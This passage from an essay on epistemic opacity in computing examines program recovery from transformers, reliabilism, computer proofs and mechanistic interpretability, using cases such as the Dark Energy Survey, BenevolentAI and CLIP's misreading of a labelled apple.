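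Their method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program in a version of RASP. The rewriting is exact if a simple linear operation can replace the steps in which the transformer rescales its internal state. But the program has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For finding the most frequent character in a text, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines.

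In the second stage, the researchers remove as many lines of the program as they can without changing its output much, then try to replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with simple operations, such as "find the same character". Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines, which count each character and choose the one with the highest count, so the four-layer network was far more complicated than its algorithm.

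The program for sorting is less obvious. Given the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the network writes 4 first. At each later step, it gives weight to the numbers larger than the one it has just written, with the most weight on the smallest of them. After 4, the most weight therefore goes to 9, then 10, then 15. Another operation keeps only the number with the most weight. When no larger number remains, the weight spreads over the whole list, which causes the network to stop.

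Huang and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the program gave the same response as the network on at least 90% of inputs, with every position in the response correct. They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested whether the networks still worked on inputs of up to 150. The method succeeded only on networks that passed this test:

| Type of task | Worked on longer inputs | Program recovered | Failed on longer inputs | Program recovered |
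| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as matching brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

These results support the idea that networks cope with longer inputs when they have learned a short general program. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute the failures on the other networks to the networks themselves rather than to the method. This is plausible but hard to verify, because the method also failed on five networks that did handle longer inputs. One of them checked brackets nested up to three deep. The method recovered similar programs from networks for depths two, four and twelve, so the network for depth three may well have a short program too. In that case, the method failed because the linear replacement for the rescaling steps didn't work.

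The method also doesn't show that a recovered program is the only one that fits. It selects the shortest program that passes the 90% threshold, and changing the penalty for length can change which program it selects. The programs recovered with different penalties were often similar, but for copying text in which no pair of neighbouring characters occurs twice, the researchers recovered two that work differently. One combines information about three characters in a single operation, while the other uses only the operations for choosing positions and gathering information.

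Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, because the model's training text is too varied. They suggest that language models may still contain short programs for particular tasks. One program they recovered copies text by finding the previous occurrence of the current character and repeating the character that followed it. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models. Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their method can recover such programs from language models.

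## When can one do without knowing the structure?

Researchers have so far recovered whole algorithms only from small networks, so people who use larger ones must do so without knowing the whole algorithm. How much this matters depends on what they want from the system.

### Trial and error

Humphreys argued in 2004 that where scientists can't remove opacity, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". He advised them to improve their models by trial and error instead, treating the path from a model's equations to its solutions as a black box.

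Engineers already correct many neural networks without knowing their structure. When Google's researchers found that their network associated dumbbells with arms, it was hard to say which neurons to change, because no separate part of the network dealt with arms. Creel notes that researchers usually handle such problems by retraining the network, perhaps on pictures of dumbbells without arms. They can then test the new network without learning how it or the old one works.

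Trial and error works well when people soon find out whether an answer was right and can tolerate some wrong ones. Weather forecasters can check a forecast the next day, but nobody can check a climate projection for 2100 in time to correct the model.

Even a good record may not rule out rare disasters. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, notes that Humphreys himself later recognized that an error can be serious yet too infrequent to affect a system's statistics. For us to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, it would have to pass about 30,000 tests in a row, drawn at random from the cases it will handle in use.

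Creel accepts that a system's record matters, but argues that scientists, programmers and the public also want reasons for its results and are right to want them. For example, doctors often avoid diagnostic systems that give no reasons, even ones that reduce errors. This is a practical drawback of opacity, but it doesn't show that the doctors are right, since their patients might be better off if they used a system that reduces errors.

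### Two programs that disagreed

Creel also warns that errors can survive in software that experts trust. Her example comes from the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study why the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Krause, Eifler and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results*, describe two independent programs that the project developed to predict how galaxies cluster and how gravity distorts their images. Each program used a different standard package, CAMB or CLASS, to calculate how matter is spread through the universe.

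The two programs should have made the same predictions from the same inputs, but at first they didn't. The team compared intermediate results, such as distances, as well as final ones. They also varied the model's 27 parameters one at a time. The first rounds of comparison exposed coding errors. Later rounds dealt with numerical details, such as how accurately the programs calculated integrals. By the end, the disagreement was negligible compared with the survey's statistical uncertainty.

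Creel describes this as a comparison of CLASS and CAMB that revealed integration errors unknown to cosmologists. But Krause and colleagues don't say that the errors were in either package, so the errors may have been in the surrounding code. Krause and colleagues also distinguish the coding errors from the accuracy of the integrals.

The case still shows that experts can overlook errors in their own code, but it supports Humphreys as well as Creel, because nobody has to understand two programs to see that their answers differ. Structural knowledge becomes useful when people look for the cause of the difference. To compare one program's distances with the other's, the team had to know where each program calculated them. The first intermediate result that differs shows roughly where the error is. People can also compare the answers of two neural networks, but they seldom know which internal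 values ought to match.

Comparing two programs can't reveal an error they share. CAMB and CLASS used the same fitted formula for how matter clusters on small scales, so a mistake in that formula would have affected both predictions. The team addressed their model's limits separately, by excluding the small scales where it was least accurate.

### Reliability without transparency

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended computational reliabilism, a theory of when people are justified in believing a computer's output. It draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, for instance, but they are usually justified in believing what they see.

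In Durán's current version, people are justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable system. A system is reliable if it would give true outputs most of the time across an appropriate range of cases, so a good record is evidence of reliability but doesn't guarantee it. Durán describes three kinds of evidence, called reliability indicators. Technical indicators include error rates, checks against real data and the past success of the methods used. Scientific indicators cover whether the system incorporates expert knowledge and established theories. Social indicators cover whether other scientists can replicate the results and whether the results survive criticism.

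Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched a map of known relationships among diseases, genes and drugs. It identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Another scientist warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The team that used BenevolentAI largely accepted this concern for some patients, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. The debate was about how the drug works in the body, so scientists could settle it without knowing how the program found the drug.

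Durán argues that a high score isn't enough to justify believing a system's output. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to identify criminals from about 1,850 ID photos. Its AUC-ROC was 0.954, which Durán treats as 95% accuracy, although AUC-ROC measures how well a system ranks cases, not how many it classifies correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised the photos. But it may have relied on something like facial expressions that happened to differ between the photos of criminals and non-criminals. Durán objects that the network had no connection to established knowledge about crime, so nobody was justified in believing its classifications.

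Durán adds that transparency wouldn't have helped, because justifying an output by pointing to the functions that produced it is circular. This is true if the functions are the only evidence. But if people had inspected the network and found that it relied on expressions, they would have had a good reason to reject its outputs. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explainable AI could make a similar argument.

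Reliability in one setting may not carry over to another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched those of local doctors. Another system predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. This pattern did appear in the hospital records, but it may have reflected the extra care these patients received. If so, a hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would deprive them of that care, and the prediction would no longer hold.

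Computational reliabilism also depends on structural knowledge more than it first appears to. Its technical indicators include how developers handle kludges and whether they have formally verified the code, and they need to know the code well to do either. Users then rely on the developers' structural knowledge, as the reader of a manual does. Perhaps nobody has such knowledge of a trained network, in which case the argument for the network's reliability has to rest on the other indicators. Durán admits that these can conflict and doesn't say how to weigh them.

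### Understanding the world with an opaque model

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people who can't explain how a model works can often still use it to explain other things. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for two groups of people. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the coin moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city, and it does so whether people run it by hand or write it in any programming language.

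The model doesn't show that preferences actually segregated any real city. Showing that requires evidence about why people move, and researchers began testing the model against such evidence only years later. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding is not opacity but "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is meant to explain.

She supports this with three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

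- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from health records. It had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, possibly because doctors routinely test for it. The network may therefore rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and it is less clear what it shows about the causes of disease.
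- The third guesses people's sexual orientation from photos on dating websites. Its developers took its success as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and facial features. But the network also picks up grooming and the way people pose, so it gives almost no understanding of the causes of orientation.

The comparison shows that evidence about the link matters, but not that opacity is harmless. Three plants that get equally little water may grow differently because of the light, but all would grow better with more water.

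Schelling's model also differs from the networks in that people know its algorithm and can ignore only how a particular program carries it out. They therefore have functional transparency without structural transparency, whereas with the networks they usually lack both. Sullivan accepts that a model gives little understanding if people know only its inputs and outputs. But she thinks people know enough about the networks because they know how engineers trained them and can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the answer.

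A saliency map can show that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Without this information, people couldn't tell whether evidence about wolves' appearance was relevant to the network's answers. They therefore need to know which features a network uses before they can connect its answers to evidence about the world, though they may not need to know how its weights detect those features. In later work, Sullivan says explicitly that the features matter, not the inner details. She also argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that people need both stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model when mistakes would be more harmful.

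### Knowing that a theorem is true

Mathematicians usually want a proof, however good a system's record is. Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four colour theorem was too long for anyone to check by hand. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that our knowledge of the theorem therefore depends on assuming that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Since only experience can support this assumption, he concluded that we know the theorem empirically, as we know the result of an experiment.

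Duede and Davey disagree. They think Appel and Haken knew the result a priori, meaning that its justification doesn't depend on experience. They follow the philosopher Tyler Burge, who compared computers to memory. A mathematician who uses a result she proved this morning relies on her memory, but her new proof doesn't include the claim that her memory is reliable. She may trust her memory unless she has a reason not to. On this view, Appel and Haken could trust their program in the same way, because it carried out reasoning they understood and could have done themselves, given enough time.

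This argument depends on transparency. Burge imagines a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, we have good reason to believe the next claim, but that reason is the genius's record, not a proof. Duede and Davey argue that the same is true of their imaginary network for the four colour problem, however good its record.

Duede and Davey also describe a way around the problem. If an opaque system writes out its proof in small formal steps, a second program can check that each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. People can understand this checker completely, even if the proof is too long to read and they don't know how the first system found it. Duede and Davey conclude that people can then know the theorem a priori. The checker shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, so people still have to check that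 the statement means what they intended.

Sometimes an answer is easy to check without a formal proof. If a network gave a colouring of each graph instead of just answering "yes", anyone could check that no line joins two points of the same colour.

Duede and Davey give a real example from 2023, when researchers used a language model to find a large cap set. This is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points have coordinates that add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For points with eight coordinates, the largest cap set known before then had 496 points. The language model repeatedly wrote and revised short programs for constructing cap sets until one produced a set of 512.

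Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check this result. Any two points rule out exactly one other point, so the direct check is to go through all 130,816 pairs and make sure that the point each one rules out is missing. Few people would do that by hand, but a program of a few lines can, and its structure is easy to understand. Mathematicians didn't need to know anything about the language model's structure to check the result.

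### Is testing enough for safety?

Systems that control traffic or screen luggage usually give answers without proofs. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that making such systems safe requires knowing how their parts work together. Engineers can test only a tiny share of possible inputs, because there are more than 10^120 possible black-and-white pictures of even 20 by 20 pixels. Methods such as LIME explain single decisions but don't show how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations.

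Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary tests. Researchers studied the inside of the model and found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner could be dangerous.

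The example shows that knowing about a model's internals can suggest tests people might not otherwise think of. But the researchers didn't need to understand CLIP as a whole, since a few neurons were enough to explain the mistake. And anyone who thought of putting a label on an apple could have found the mistake without looking inside the model.

Kästner and Crook's main example of successful research also explains only part of what a system does. Chris Olah and colleagues studied how InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, detects curves. They traced connections through its first five layers and found that early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones respond to full curves. To test this account, they set a new network's weights by hand to follow the same procedure, and its responses closely resembled those of the original.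 This is good evidence that they understood a mechanism with more than 50,000 weights, but detecting curves is only a small part of classifying images.

Kästner and Crook reply to several objections of this kind. They argue that people can benefit from a model's structure without explaining every weight, since many patterns recur within it, and that findings about one model may apply to others. They accept that the research is expensive, that it may be worth doing only when the stakes are high, and that it can't predict every effect of using a system in society.

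These replies make their position more plausible but weaken the claim that safety requires understanding the whole system. Partial knowledge can reveal a particular danger, but ruling out all serious dangers requires knowing that the unstudied parts are harmless too. Neither ordinary testing nor understanding a few circuits well can show that.

### Different purposes

Creel thinks people should look for the form of transparency that suits their purpose. Doctors who use a diagnostic system may want a short list of the symptoms behind a diagnosis. A record of the system's steps would be useless to them, but it could help the engineers who maintain the system. The table applies this idea more widely and includes cases where people can do without transparency.

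| Purpose | What people need to know | When they need to know the structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting familiar cases | How well the system has done on similar cases | Rarely, if errors are cheap and soon come to light |
| Predicting new cases | Which features the system relies on, and whether they will still be a good guide | When tests can't show which features it relies on |
| Finding faults | What the right answer is, or what an independent system gives | When they want to trace a fault to its source |
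| Changing behaviour | Whether the change worked and what else it affected | When they want to alter one part instead of retraining the system |
| Explaining something in the world | Which features the model uses, and what evidence connects them to the thing explained | When the explanation depends on how the model combines those features |
| Explaining the system itself | Which procedure it follows and how its parts carry it out | Always, at the level of detail the question calls for |
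| Proving a theorem | That each step of the proof is valid | For the program that checks the proof, but not for the system that found it |
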